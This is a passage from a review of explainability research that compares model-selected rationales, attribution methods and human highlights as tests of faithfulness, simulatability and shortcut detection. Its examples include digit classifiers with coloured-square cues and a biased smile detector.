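Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking words step by step and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words that the model had named caused the steepest early drop. Masking words according to attributions from gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation generally caused a smaller drop over the first 5% to 10% of masked tokens. They conclude that the models' own selections are at least as faithful as human rationales.

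However, the comparison favours the models' selections and the human rationales over the attributions. Neither comes with a ranking, so the researchers tested which words lowered the model's preference most and masked those first, whereas for the attributions they used the order the attributions gave. When the researchers masked the model's selections in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The result shows that these selections contain influential words, but not that a model can identify which ones matter most.

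Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's answers, which requires no human rationale. They gave three language models 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then tried to predict each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first.

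| Explanation | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Single words were useless for predicting a model's answers, however well they might match a human highlight. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2. The reasoning mostly helped GPT-5-mini find information in the passage, which makes this test a weaker measure of faithfulness.

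### Agreement as a score for whole models

*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, averages agreement over a dataset and reports it as a property of the model, alongside accuracy. One of its measures is the share of images in which the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the region that matters to people.

Two models were trained to recognise handwritten digits in images with a small coloured square in one corner. The colour revealed the digit in one model's training images and was random in the other's. On test images where the colour revealed the digit, both models were at least 98% accurate. For the model trained with random colours, the most important pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of images. For the other model, it was on the digit in only 4.8% of images and in the square in 93.7%. Average agreement therefore showed that one model was using the colour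 as a shortcut, which could not be seen from its accuracy on those test images.

A second experiment worked less well than it first appears. Bang and colleagues trained a model to detect smiles in photographs where people with black hair smiled far more often than people with blond hair. Its most important pixel was never on the mouth, compared with 26.3% of images for a model trained on balanced data. This seems to expose the bias. But they also trained three more models on balanced data, with almost equal accuracy:

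| Model | Most important pixel on the mouth | Most important pixel on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Model B's score for the mouth is almost the same as the biased model's, even though Model B was trained on balanced photographs. A low score can therefore be a reason to examine a model more closely, but it can't establish that the model is biased. Testing the biased model on blond people who smile and black-haired people who don't showed the bias much more directly, because its accuracy on those photographs was worse than guessing.

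Bang and colleagues also scored 195 image classifiers. Average intersection-over-union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another attribution method. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because their gradients form rectangular patches. Agreement did not predict how well a model adapted to a new set of images. Comparing such scores makes sense only between models with the same architecture and attribution method.

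### Where agreement is the right test

Agreement is a reasonable measure when the aim is to show people highlights they will find convincing, but it is indirect, because annotators choose words without seeing the model's highlights. Brandl and Eberle cite earlier work in which people did not necessarily prefer explanations written by humans to those written by language models. If the aim is to satisfy content moderators, asking them to rate the highlights is more direct.

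Agreement can also help find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test a model on reversed punctuation or on people with blond hair. A low agreement score can point them to texts worth reading even when they don't suspect a particular cue, which makes it useful for deciding what to test next.

Some models limit what the prediction can depend on. In ERASER's two-part models, for example, the second part receives only the words that the first part selected. Agreement then measures how closely the evidence behind the prediction matches what people marked. But it doesn't show why the first part, which receives the whole text, selected those words.

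Agreement is most useful on texts where researchers know which words matter because they planted them. Suppose a model learns from reviews in which punctuation reveals the label, and reversing the punctuation reverses nearly all its predictions. This shows that the model relies on the planted marks, so an attribution method that ranks them low is wrong. The coloured squares are useful for the same reason. Removing the link between colour and digit cut the accuracy of the model trained on it from 99.6% to 46.1%, which confirms that the attribution correctly identified the square as important.

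The same scores and chance corrections work for planted words and human rationales, but with planted words, an error counts only against the attribution method. A method that finds planted punctuation may still miss subtler cues in ordinary text, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.
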